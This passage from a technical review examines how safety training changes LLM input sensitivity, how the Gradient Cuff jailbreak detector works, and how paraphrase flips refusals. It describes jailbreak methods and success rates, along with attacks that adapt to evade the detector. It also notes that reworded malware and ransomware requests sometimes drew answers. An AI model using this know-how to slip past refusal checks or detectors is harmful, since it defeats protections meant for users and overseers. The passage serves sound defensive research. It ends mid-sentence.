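*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison in a setting where the researchers controlled all the training data. Each input contains two task tokens, which represent operations such as "design", and 15 to 25 text tokens, which represent the object of the operation, such as "cycle" or "bomb". The text tokens are generated by a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building strings at random. Each task token specifies a fixed table for replacing every text token with another, and the correct output is the text after both replacements.

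Neither the task token nor the text makes an input unsafe by itself, just as designing a cycle and describing the history of bombs are both harmless. The researchers divided part of the grammar into two halves. Of the ten task tokens that appear in safety training, eight are safe with text from one half and two are safe with text from the other. The remaining combinations are unsafe. The correct response to an unsafe input is a "null" token, which represents a refusal.

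The model has six layers and about three million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Llama-2 7B. It first learned the grammar and the tasks, and then underwent safety training by supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or unlearning. Unlearning raises the probability of the preferred output and directly lowers the probability of the unsafe one. All three methods worked on ordinary inputs. The model produced null tokens for unsafe inputs with at least 99.6% accuracy and followed instructions for safe ones with at least 98.6% accuracy. Because the model could already follow instructions before this stage, any change in sensitivity comes from the safety training.

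Jain and colleagues measured sensitivity as the gradient norm of the highest logit when the model predicts its first output token. They call this local Lipschitzness, although it is the slope at a single point and not the largest slope in a neighbourhood. After safety training, the gradient norm was lower for unsafe inputs and higher for safe ones. The drop for unsafe inputs was larger with DPO and unlearning than with supervised fine-tuning. They report these results as histograms without averages, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

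An intervention on the weights supports a causal link. The researchers built models with weights W + αΔW, where W is a weight matrix before safety training, ΔW is the change from training, and α is between 0 and 1.5. As α increased, the gradient norms of safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart, and this continued past α = 1, the trained model.

Jain and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity to the lack of variety in refusals. If the correct response to every unsafe input is the same, changing one unsafe input into another should not change the output. This explanation has little to do with safety, since a model that learned to answer every cooking question with the same sentence should also become less sensitive to changes in cooking questions. Training such a model as a control would show how much of the drop comes from learning to refuse and how much from learning any fixed response.

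The choice of output also complicates the comparison. For an unsafe input, the highest logit belongs to an answer token before safety training and to the null token afterwards, so the two gradients are of different outputs. Using a refusal score in both models would avoid this problem. It could also change which class of prompt appears more sensitive, since the jailbreak detector Gradient Cuff relies on the refusal loss being steeper around malicious prompts than around benign ones.

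### How one weight change can affect two classes differently

Jain and colleagues also examined how ΔW produces the change, focusing on the first matrix in the MLPs of the last two layers, which turns a vector of 192 numbers into a vector of 768. The original matrix W can produce outputs in at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. The directions it cannot produce make up its left null space.

They found that the output of ΔW lies mostly in this null space. ΔW also has a much larger effect on the hidden states of unsafe inputs than on those of safe inputs, where the effect is close to zero. On this account, safety training adds a component to unsafe inputs that the original weights could not have produced, and leaves safe inputs almost unchanged. The two kinds of input then form separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers.

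Some overlap with the null space is expected by chance, because the null space covers at least three-quarters of the dimensions. A random direction would typically have a projection of about 0.87 onto it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A more informative comparison is with a model tuned on ordinary instructions, whose weight changes had a much smaller projection.

A two-dimensional example shows what the null-space account can explain. Suppose the first coordinate of an input x represents what the user wants, and the second represents how harmful the request looks. A benign prompt is at (1, 0) and a harmful one at (1, 1). Before safety training, the layer keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. Safety training adds a matrix that lets the second coordinate through. With a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

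W = [1 0; 0 0]  ΔW = [0 0; 0 1]  W + ΔW = [1 0; 0 1]

Before safety training, the layer sends both prompts to (1, 0). Afterwards, it still sends the benign prompt to (1, 0) but sends the harmful prompt to (1, 1), so the two are separated, as in Jain's clusters.

A linear layer is equally sensitive to safe and unsafe prompts, both before and after safety training. The layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so its Jacobian is W for every x. Safety training changes the Jacobian to W + ΔW, which is also the same for both kinds of prompt. Jain and colleagues likewise note that the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer depends only on its weights. Any difference in sensitivity between safe and unsafe prompts must therefore come from operations whose slope depends on the input. In a transformer, these are attention, normalization, and the activation functions that gate each unit.

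Suppose the next unit calculates a score for answering, using an activation function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero:

score = max(0, y₁ − 3y₂)

where y is the output of the linear layer. Before safety training, y₂ is always zero, so the score is 1 and the gradient norm is 1 for every prompt in the table.

| Prompt | Position | Gradient norm before | Score after | Gradient norm after |
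|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Harmful | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.4 | 3.16 |

For the benign and harmful prompts, the gradient norm changes in the same directions that Jain and colleagues found. It falls for the harmful prompt because the ReLU has switched off, and it rises for the benign prompt because the answer now also depends on how harmful the prompt looks. Without the ReLU, the gradient norm after safety training would be 3.16 for all three prompts.

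The zero for the harmful prompt is also a poor measure of how hard the model would be to jailbreak. The score becomes positive once the second coordinate drops below 1/3, so an attacker only has to make the request look less harmful.

If sensitivity for safe inputs rose in Jain's model for the same reason as in this example, the increase should be mainly along the direction that separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. Measuring directional sensitivity would test this. An increase spread over many directions would suggest a more general effect of further training.

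Attention and normalization can also make sensitivity depend on the input. Attention does so because the weight it gives each token varies with the prompt. But the evidence suggests that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large come from the MLPs. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that holding attention fixed had only a small effect, and that a version of the model without layer normalization had almost identical plateaus. In real models, a boundary also involves far more than one unit. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates switched on or off as a path crossed a single boundary between stable regions.

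### Jailbreaks in the synthetic model

Jain and colleagues built several kinds of jailbreak for their model. The two-task attack combines a safe task token with an unsafe one, like a prompt that asks for both the history and the design of a bomb. The mixed-text attack draws text from both halves of the grammar, like a request to design a cycle and a bomb. The unfamiliar-task attack uses a task token that never appeared in safety training but means the same as one that did, much like translating a harmful request into a language the safety data did not cover.

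The table gives the attack success rates for models trained at the higher of two learning rates.

| Safety training | Two-task | Mixed-text | Unfamiliar-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Jain and colleagues argue that lower sensitivity to unsafe inputs makes attacks harder to build. The results for the two-task attack fit this, since DPO and unlearning lowered sensitivity the most and also resisted that attack best. But the mixed-text and unfamiliar-task attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against every method. With DPO, cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised the two-task attack's success rate to 56.1% but slightly lowered the rates for the other two, to 93.5% and 93.6%. Whether low sensitivity goes with resistance therefore depends heavily on the attack.

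Successful jailbreaks had gradient norms closer to those of safe inputs than ordinary unsafe inputs did, although the histograms did not fully overlap. Stronger attacks produced more overlap. When Jain and colleagues attached one to ten optimized embeddings to unsafe inputs, the gradient norms moved closer to those of safe inputs as the number of embeddings increased. ΔW had little effect on the hidden states of jailbreaks. They conclude that a jailbreak works by producing hidden states so similar to those of safe inputs that the learned safety change does not act on them. The jailbreak in the two-dimensional example works in roughly the same way.

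Part of the resemblance between jailbreaks and safe inputs arises because the analysis included only successful jailbreaks, which the model answers by definition. The highest logit then belongs to an answer token, as it does for safe inputs, and this alone could make the gradient norms more similar. Comparing successful attacks with failed attempts of the same kind would show whether sensitivity provides any information beyond how the model responded.

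### What a clean comparison needs

The sensitivity results come from the synthetic model. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B to check other parts of their account. They built 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts from word pairs such as "design" and "cycle" (safe) or "design" and "bomb" (unsafe). In the chat models, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters. In Llama-2, the weight changes also lay largely in the null space of the original weights, but chance alone would give a projection of about 0.79.

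Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the researchers had to compare the pretrained model with the chat model. The two also differ in everything the chat model learned about following instructions and holding a conversation.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a reason to take this problem seriously. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which the weights changed between the base model and the aligned model. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of the new weight change along those directions. Keeping this part improved maths more after the maths training, and made the model more harmful after the harmful training, than keeping an equally large part along random directions. They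 got the same result with the directions from a separate round of training on safety data alone.

The directions that alignment changes most therefore seem to be ones where any weight change has a large effect on behavior. When the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data and removed these directions from the weight change, maths performance and harmfulness fell together, so the removal did not isolate safety either.

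Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping subspaces. This finding and the clusters in Jain's study can both be true, because separate clusters can lie in the same subspace. For example, points around +1 and points around −1 on the same line form two clusters in one one-dimensional subspace. The stronger claim, that safety training acts through directions reserved for unsafe inputs, has much better support in the synthetic model than in full-sized ones.

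A clean comparison would train three copies of a model that already follows instructions: one on refusals, one on the same amount of ordinary instruction data, and one on a fixed response to some harmless topic. If sensitivity to harmful prompts fell only in the first copy, the drop would be specific to refusal training. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) moves toward this comparison by applying DPO with refusal pairs to base models, so the researchers know what the additional training contained.

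The prompts have to match as well. *Skin-Deep* (2026) gives the base and aligned models the same prompts and matches the lengths of harmful and benign prompts. Small differences in format can also matter when researchers measure at the last token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimated a harm direction from prompts in which 84% of harmful instructions ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of harmless ones. A difference in sensitivity at that position could come from the punctuation. The earlier controls for chat templates and refusal probability apply here too.

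One pair of models is not enough, because training runs differ. In the same study, how strongly each prompt pointed in the harm direction correlated only moderately between models trained with the same recipe (average corrected correlation 0.41). Repeating the comparison with several runs would show whether the change in sensitivity is larger than the variation between runs.

No published study appears to have repeated Jain's gradient-norm comparison on a full-sized language model. Later comparisons of base and tuned models have measured other things, such as the output of the Jacobian lens or the response to perturbed hidden states.

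*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this question in the models it compares, which are instruction-tuned models and their preference-trained versions. It covers four families of 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. The paper measures torsion, roughly how much the hidden states rotate from one layer to the next. The change in torsion distinguished safe from unsafe prompts with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

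Preference training therefore changed the processing of the two classes differently. But hidden states can rotate more between layers without the output becoming easier to change, so torsion is not a measure of input sensitivity. Preference training also teaches more than safety. As a control, the researchers compared a model with itself and found almost no change in torsion. This rules out numerical noise, but any further training might have had a similar effect. Sensitivity could be tested directly on the same pairs of models with little extra work.

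## Is the probability of refusal steeper around malicious prompts?

In Jain's synthetic model, safety training made the output less sensitive to changes in unsafe inputs. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) reported that the probability of refusal is steeper around malicious prompts than around benign ones, which looks like the opposite pattern. The paper's well-known jailbreak detector uses this difference to decide which prompts to block. The experiments used two full-sized chat models and real attacks. The reported effect is large for at least one kind of attack, but the quantity measured is not quite a gradient, and some of it is sampling noise.

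### How Gradient Cuff works

A chatbot samples its responses at random, so the same malicious prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt x as the probability that the model does not refuse it:

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of refusal. The refusal loss should be near 1 for a benign prompt and near 0 for a plain harmful one. For a successful jailbreak prompt it is high again, because the model usually answers.

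To estimate the refusal loss, they sample N responses and search each one for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot":

f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

Backpropagation can't pass through sampled text and a keyword search, so they use finite differences. They draw a random vector u from a standard normal distribution, with one number for each embedding dimension. They multiply it by a small step μ, add the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt, and sample N responses to the altered prompt. The difference quotient is

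q = ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ

They do this for P random directions and combine the results into an estimated gradient:

g(x) = (1/P) × Σ qᵢuᵢ

The paper's formula leaves out the division by P, but its reported scores are consistent with an average. The prompt's score is the length of g(x).

The detector has two steps:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt. If more than half are refusals, block the prompt.
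2. Otherwise, calculate the score and block the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

Hu and colleagues set the threshold on a separate collection of benign prompts, so that the two steps together block no more than a chosen share of them, usually 5%. They used N = 10, P = 10 and μ = 0.02. The first step takes 10 responses and the second takes 100, so each prompt needs up to 110.

### What it detected

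The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and altered them with six attacks. GCG uses an optimizer to choose a string of tokens to add to the request. AutoDAN rewords the request with a genetic algorithm, while PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write and refine a new wording. The other two attacks encode the request in Base64 or translate it into German, French, Swedish or Chinese. The benign prompts were 100 ordinary requests that users sent to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The target models were LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 70,000 user conversations.

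The detection rates below count a prompt as detected if either step blocks it or the model refuses it afterwards, so they include refusals that would have happened without the detector. Vicuna alone refused 23.3% of the attack prompts.

| | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts detected, first step only | 69.8% | 29.6% |
| Both steps, threshold set for 1% of benign prompts | 79.7% | 53.6% |
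| Both steps, threshold set for 5% of benign prompts | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Benign test prompts refused at the 5% setting | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Of the attack prompts that would otherwise have got through, the gradient step caught 61% on LLaMA-2 and 63% on Vicuna at the 5% setting. Detection varied a lot between attacks, ranging on Vicuna from 49.2% for AutoDAN to 100% for Base64.

Many of these attack prompts did not draw harmful responses. Measured by a keyword search for refusals, 76.7% of them succeeded against undefended Vicuna, compared with 46.4% when GPT-4 judged the responses. Gradient Cuff cut the GPT-4-judged rate to 13.0%, so it still works under a stricter definition of success, but many of the prompts it flags are ones the model neither refused nor answered harmfully.

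Classifying the prompt's text works about as well as measuring steepness in most cases. Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to recognize unsafe content, detected 77.3% of the attacks on Vicuna and wrongly flagged 4.0% of benign prompts. On LLaMA-2 it detected 76.0% of attacks, fewer than Gradient Cuff, but only because it missed nearly all the Base64 prompts. Without those, both detectors average about 90%. Steepness seems most useful for prompts whose content a classifier can't interpret.

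Hu and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt to the detector. In adaptive PAIR, the attacking model receives a refusal message whenever Gradient Cuff blocks its prompt, and then rewrites the prompt. This cut detection of PAIR on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6% but had no effect on LLaMA-2. Adaptive GCG searches for a suffix that works on both the original prompt and noisy copies of it. This cut detection on Vicuna only from 89.2% to 88.0%. Fluent rewording therefore seems to work better than optimizing a suffix for finding prompts that pass the detector and get an answer.

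### A narrow peak

Jailbreak prompts that always succeed have the highest scores, even though the refusal loss has zero slope at those prompts because it is at its maximum of 1.

Chen, who also co-wrote *Gradient Cuff*, plots Vicuna's average refusal loss as noise moves the embeddings in two random directions. For 100 benign prompts, the surface is flat and close to 1. For 100 GCG prompts, it peaks at the unaltered prompt and falls quickly on every side. Because Gradient Cuff compares the prompt with points some distance away, its score mostly measures how narrow that peak is.

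The scores confirm this. Suppose the model answers the original prompt every time and refuses every altered copy. Each difference quotient is then −1/0.02 = −50. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of both models' embeddings, are nearly at right angles to one another, so the score comes to about

50 × √(4096 / 10) ≈ 1,012

For GCG prompts on LLaMA-2, Hu and colleagues report a median and a 75th percentile of 1,013.24. This is the highest score the detector can normally give, so at least half of these prompts reached the ceiling.

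Dividing a score by 1,012 converts it into the typical change in the refusal rate between the original prompt and its altered copies.

| | LLaMA-2 score | Change in refusal rate | Vicuna score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | 429 | 42 points | 131 | 13 points |
| Median GCG prompt | 1,013 | 100 points | 876 | 87 points |
| Median adaptive GCG prompt | 930 | 92 points | 636 | 63 points |

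If a prompt lay just to one side of a flat boundary, a random step would be as likely to move it away from refusal as towards it, and all ten steps would lead to refusal for only about one prompt in 1,000. For LLaMA-2, all ten did so for at least half of the prompts, so these GCG prompts must sit in small pockets of compliance surrounded by refusal. This fits how GCG works, since the optimizer picks exact tokens for their combined effect, which any disturbance can spoil.

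The noise may instead make the prompt unreadable, so that the model apologizes for not understanding, and a search for "Sorry" would count that apology as a refusal. This can't fully explain the result, because benign prompts got the same noise and their refusal loss stayed close to 1. The explanation is harder to rule out for Base64 prompts, which a 7-billion-parameter model can barely read even without noise.

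### Is the step small enough to be local?

The step of 0.02 applies to every coordinate, so in 4,096 dimensions the vector added to each token has a length of about 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28.

Whether 1.28 is large depends on the length of the embeddings. *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability* (Chung, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the length of a token's embedding as roughly √d times the standard deviation of its entries, where d is the number of dimensions. If that standard deviation is 0.02, the noise is as long as the embedding.

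Some published embedding lengths are in that range or below it. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports an embedding length of 1.13 for the token that marks the start of the text in Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.14 for the one in Mistral-7B. The same noise would be about as long as the first embedding and nine times as long as the second. These figures give only a rough idea of scale, because they cover one token from each model and Hu and colleagues tested neither model.

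Adversarial training offers another comparison for the step size in Gradient Cuff. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) trains LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to withstand embedding changes of up to 5% of the average embedding length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also uses a radius of 0.05, and tries values up to 0.1 on Vicuna-7B. If the embeddings of LLaMA-2 have a length of around 1, a step in Gradient Cuff is about 25 times as long as the largest change in the 2024 study.

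Those attacks choose the most harmful direction, though, while a random step spreads its length over all 4,096 directions. It moves a token by only about 0.02 along any single direction picked in advance, such as the one that affects refusal most. The measurement could therefore still be fairly local if refusal depends on a few directions. But the pockets around GCG prompts suggest that refusal depends on many small effects at once, in which case the measurement covers a wide neighbourhood and the score shouldn't be read as a derivative.

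Ten responses per point are too few to check this with smaller steps, because dividing by a smaller step magnifies the sampling noise.

### How much of the score is sampling noise?

Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time however the embeddings change, so the true slope is zero. With ten responses, each estimate of the refusal rate has a standard error of √(0.25/10), or 0.16. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.22, and dividing by 0.02 gives a difference quotient of about 11 in each direction. Over ten directions, this produces a typical score of 226.

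The same calculation works for other refusal rates, always assuming that the true rate doesn't change.

| Refusal rate | Typical score from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 99 |
| 10% | 136 |
| 30% | 207 |
| 50% | 226 |

A prompt that Vicuna refused one time in ten would often exceed its threshold of 131 through noise alone, even if the probability of refusal were the same for all nearby prompts. Noise alone would rarely reach LLaMA-2's threshold of 429. Typical GCG scores are far higher than noise can explain on either model, so the probability of refusal does change steeply around GCG prompts. This is less clear for attacks that produce fluent text, such as PAIR and TAP. The model may refuse their prompts some of the time without that probability changing sharply nearby, and on Vicuna the detector would block many of them either way.

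The score mixes two quantities, how fast the refusal rate changes and how uncertain the model is about refusing. This matters a great deal for diagnosis but hardly at all for detection, because benign prompts are almost never refused, so a prompt refused in one of every ten responses is already suspicious. A fair control would sample all 110 responses from the unaltered prompt and block it if the refusal rate exceeded a low threshold, set so that the control blocks the same share of benign prompts as Gradient Cuff. The first step of Gradient Cuff is a weak version of this control, since it uses only ten responses and a threshold of one half.

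One of Hu's experiments suggests that the altered prompts do add information. Hu increased the number of responses per prompt from 10 to 40 in two ways. Going from one direction to seven, with five responses at each point, raised average detection by 13.7 percentage points. Going from 5 responses at each point to 20, with a single direction, raised it by only 2.6 points. If noise in the refusal rates had been the main problem, the extra responses at each point should have helped more. However, using more directions also averages out some of the noise, so part of the larger gain may come from that.

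Hu and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient approaches the true one as N and P grow, but at the settings they used, their error bound is too loose to distinguish steep prompts from flat ones. The bound includes the term √d × ε/μ, where ε is the error in the estimated refusal loss. When ε is 0.1, which is smaller than the standard error at a refusal rate of one half, this term alone is 320.

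### How unsafe inputs can be both flat and steep

Jain's result and Hu's are compatible because the studies differ in both the prompts and the output.

Most of Jain's unsafe inputs were plain harmful requests, which the model refused nearly every time, whereas Hu's malicious prompts were jailbreak attacks. A plain harmful request would rarely reach the second step of Gradient Cuff, because the first step blocks anything the model refuses more than half the time. Hu and colleagues did test the 100 AdvBench requests without any attack and found that the detector handled them well, but they report only refusal rates, not scores. If a model refuses a request almost every time and still does when the embeddings shift, its refusal loss is flat near zero. The loss can still be steep around jailbreak prompts if they lie in small pockets inside that flat region.

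The results on benign prompts differ because the two methods differentiate different outputs. Jain and colleagues used the highest logit, which for a safe input belongs to the answer and should change when the question changes. The refusal loss doesn't depend on what the answer is. Requests for a poem about a cat and a poem about a dog get different answers, so the highest logit is sensitive to the change, but the model refuses neither request.

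| Prompt | Gradient norm of the highest logit (Jain, synthetic model) | Change in refusal rate under noise (Hu, chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | higher after safety training | close to zero for most prompts |
| Plain harmful | lower after safety training | not reported, probably small |
| Attack | closer to benign than plain harmful prompts are | large for GCG |

The studies probably agree that sensitivity is higher around attacks than around plain harmful requests. They disagree only about where benign prompts rank, which depends on whether one measures the content of the answer or just whether the model answers.

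On this reading, steepness indicates that a prompt is near the boundary, whatever its intent. Borderline prompts would test this best. If a harmless question about killing a Python process scores as high as an attack, the detector responds to closeness to the boundary, not malice. Few of Hu's benign prompts were likely to be borderline, because they came from everyday chatbot use and toxic ones were removed. Even so, the threshold for LLaMA-2 had to be as high as 429 to keep wrongful refusals within 5%. This implies that noise changed the refusal rate by more than 40 points for a few percent of ordinary benign prompts.

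The experiment also doesn't show that safety training caused the steepness, since Hu and colleagues didn't measure a base model. A useful comparison with one would need a more sensitive output than the refusal loss, such as the log-odds of refusal.

### Results on newer models

Most of the evidence still comes from the two original models. Chen's later comparison of eight defences again used Vicuna-7B, but replaced the Base64 and translation attacks with role-playing attacks and many-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with fake dialogues where the assistant complies. Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter had the best balance between blocking attacks and giving good answers. Token Highlighter weakens the tokens with the largest gradient norms and needs much less computation than Gradient Cuff.

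Hu and colleagues ran a smaller test on Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B, using Base64 prompts and GCG prompts built for Vicuna. Gradient Cuff raised the refusal rate for the GCG prompts from 89% to 91% on Gemma and from 76% to 97% on Qwen2. For the Base64 prompts, it raised the rate from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. The Base64 gains are large, but detecting refusals by searching for apologies is least reliable on these prompts.

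*SelfGrader* (2026) tested Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much harder to jailbreak than the older models. Gradient Cuff lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 10.0% to 2.4%. Its effect on the older models had been clearest for GCG, but here it lowered GCG's success rate only from 13.0% to 7.3%, so more than half of the successful attacks still worked. Successful GCG prompts may therefore not always sit on narrow peaks, although the choice of threshold could also explain the difference. The time per prompt rose from 0.9 to 39.8 seconds. Hu and colleagues had kept it to 4.6 seconds on Vicuna by generating many responses in parallel.

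Thresholds are a recurring problem when others reuse the method. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) includes Gradient Cuff as a baseline with the original step size and number of samples, but with a fixed threshold of 100. Hu and colleagues calibrated two thresholds, which differed by a factor of three, and both were higher than 100. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, noise alone produces a score of about 100 at a refusal rate of 5%. A good or poor result at a fixed threshold may therefore reflect the threshold more than the model's sensitivity.

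GradSafe, a related detector, has the same weakness. It looks at gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its input, when the model is made to comply with a prompt. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) adapted it to multi-turn conversations. The adapted version worked well when the benign conversations were synthetic, but much less well when they came from WildChat, a collection of real user chats, and thresholds set on the synthetic data did not carry over. It also had trouble telling benign conversations from successful Crescendo attacks, which build up to a harmful request gradually. Each message in such an attack can look reasonable given the previous ones, so there may be no sharp peak.

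## How often does rewording a prompt change whether the model refuses?

Gradient Cuff adds noise that no user could type, whereas users and evaluators see sensitivity when a model refuses a question, then answers it when it is reworded. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) reworded requests that two GPT-4-series models had refused. About 5% of the rewordings got at least a partial answer, and about 30% of the requests had at least one rewording that did. Such figures are hard to interpret because a rewording may change what the user is asking for, and a model may respond differently to the same words if asked twice.

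### Building a neighbourhood of paraphrases

In text, a neighbourhood is a set of prompts that mean the same thing. Researchers usually start from a seed prompt, have a language model rewrite it several times, and discard the rewrites that fail automatic checks. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 borderline prompts this way. They took 2,000 seeds from three existing test sets and generated five variants of each by swapping words, changing the tone, softening or hardening suspicious keywords, or rewriting the sentence. Each variant had to pass three checks:

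- The cosine similarity between its sentence embedding and the seed's had to be at least 0.60, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way.
- Its overlap with the seed in characters could be at most 0.90, which excludes near copies.
- Its combined score from three safety classifiers had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

A similarity of 0.60 is a loose standard, and two prompts on the same topic may meet it even if they make different requests. Even paraphrases written to be equivalent can differ in a way that matters. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested how models react when a user disputes their answer, using five wordings of each objection. Models abandoned their answer 0.9% of the time with one wording and 25% to 30% with three others. Those three omitted an explicit request to reconsider, and many of the apparent reversals were objections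 to the premise, such as a model replying that it has no friends who could disagree with it.

For refusal, the main danger is a rewrite that makes a harmful request milder.

### Flip rates

The simplest statistic is the flip rate, the share of rewordings that change the decision. Heverin started with 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, which asked for things like ransomware notes, keyloggers and other malware. Each request got 25 rewordings, which gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added limits, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin coded the responses by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

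| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that got at least a partial answer | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Requests with at least one such rewording | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| The same share if every rewording had an equal chance | 74% | 67% |
| Flip rate for ransomware text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Flip rate for keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Flip rate for malware code | 0% | 0% |

The third row is calculated from the first. If each rewording independently had a 5.3% chance of flipping the outcome, 25 rewordings would produce at least one flip for 74% of requests. The observed share is less than half of that, so the flips are concentrated in a minority of unstable requests, with about four flips each. Heverin also calculated the entropy of the outcomes for each request, which is zero if all 25 rewordings get the same outcome. The median was zero for both models.

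The content of the request mattered more than the style of rewording, which had only a weak association with the outcome (below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some rewordings changed the request itself. For example, a high-level, non-operational description of malware is different from the code, and providing the description is not clearly a failure.

### How much of this is chance?

Chatbots sample their responses, so the same prompt can be refused on one run and answered on another, and a flip rate for rewording needs a baseline that accounts for this. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept the wording fixed and gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (which control how random the sampling is). A judge model labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Between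 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes those flips to small numerical differences between runs and to inconsistent grading by the judge model.

Heverin used different models and prompts, so we can't simply subtract one result from the other. But repeating a prompt verbatim can change whether the model refuses for a similar share of prompts, and Heverin reports no baseline for verbatim repeats.

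Sampling several responses to each wording makes it possible to separate the two effects. If p̂ᵢ is the refusal rate for wording i, estimated from n responses, then

variance due to wording ≈ variance of the p̂ᵢ − average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(n − 1)

Suppose three wordings, with ten responses each, have refusal rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. The observed standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and the correction reduces it to 26, so most of the spread comes from the wording. With one response per wording, n − 1 is zero, so the correction can't be calculated.

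Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, provide the best-controlled evidence that wording affects refusals beyond chance. They tested eight models with up to 27 billion parameters and sampled ten responses to each version of a prompt. In borderline prompts that a model refused, they replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a harmless-sounding synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that contributed little to the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

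### Confusion among neighbouring prompts

Anonto and colleagues wanted a statistic that shows whether a model's refusals are consistent, separately from how often it refuses. For each refused prompt r, they find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted and compare r with each of them, written a:

score(a, r) = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average difference between the embeddings of matching tokens. Probability shift is the difference in the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how surprising the two prompts are as text. The confusion index of r is the average of the five scores. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

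| Model | Borderline prompts refused | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals contradict its other decisions far more often than Qwen's do. That conclusion is doubtful because the index rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike in their tokens, which if anything makes it easier to justify refusing one and accepting the other. The threshold also exaggerates small differences, since the averages differ by only 0.067 and individual prompts vary around them by about 0.03 to 0.04.

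The study also found a higher confusion rate for refused prompts that looked safe and closely resembled their seed in meaning and wording (59%) than for refused prompts that looked risky (28%). The reported percentages imply counts of only 19 of 32 and 5 of 18 prompts. A flip rate, such as the share of seeds for which a model refuses some variants and accepts others, would be easier to interpret and could be calculated from the existing paraphrase clusters.

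### Estimating rare harmful answers

Flip rates reveal little about plain harmful requests, because a model may refuse them thousands of times in a row. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the small probability of a harmful response to such requests, using 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT test set without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the queries when it always picked the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled responses per query, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the queries.

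Sampling 10,000 responses to every rewording would be too expensive, so they used importance sampling. They draw responses from a second model that is similar to the target but much more likely to answer harmfully, then correct for the difference:

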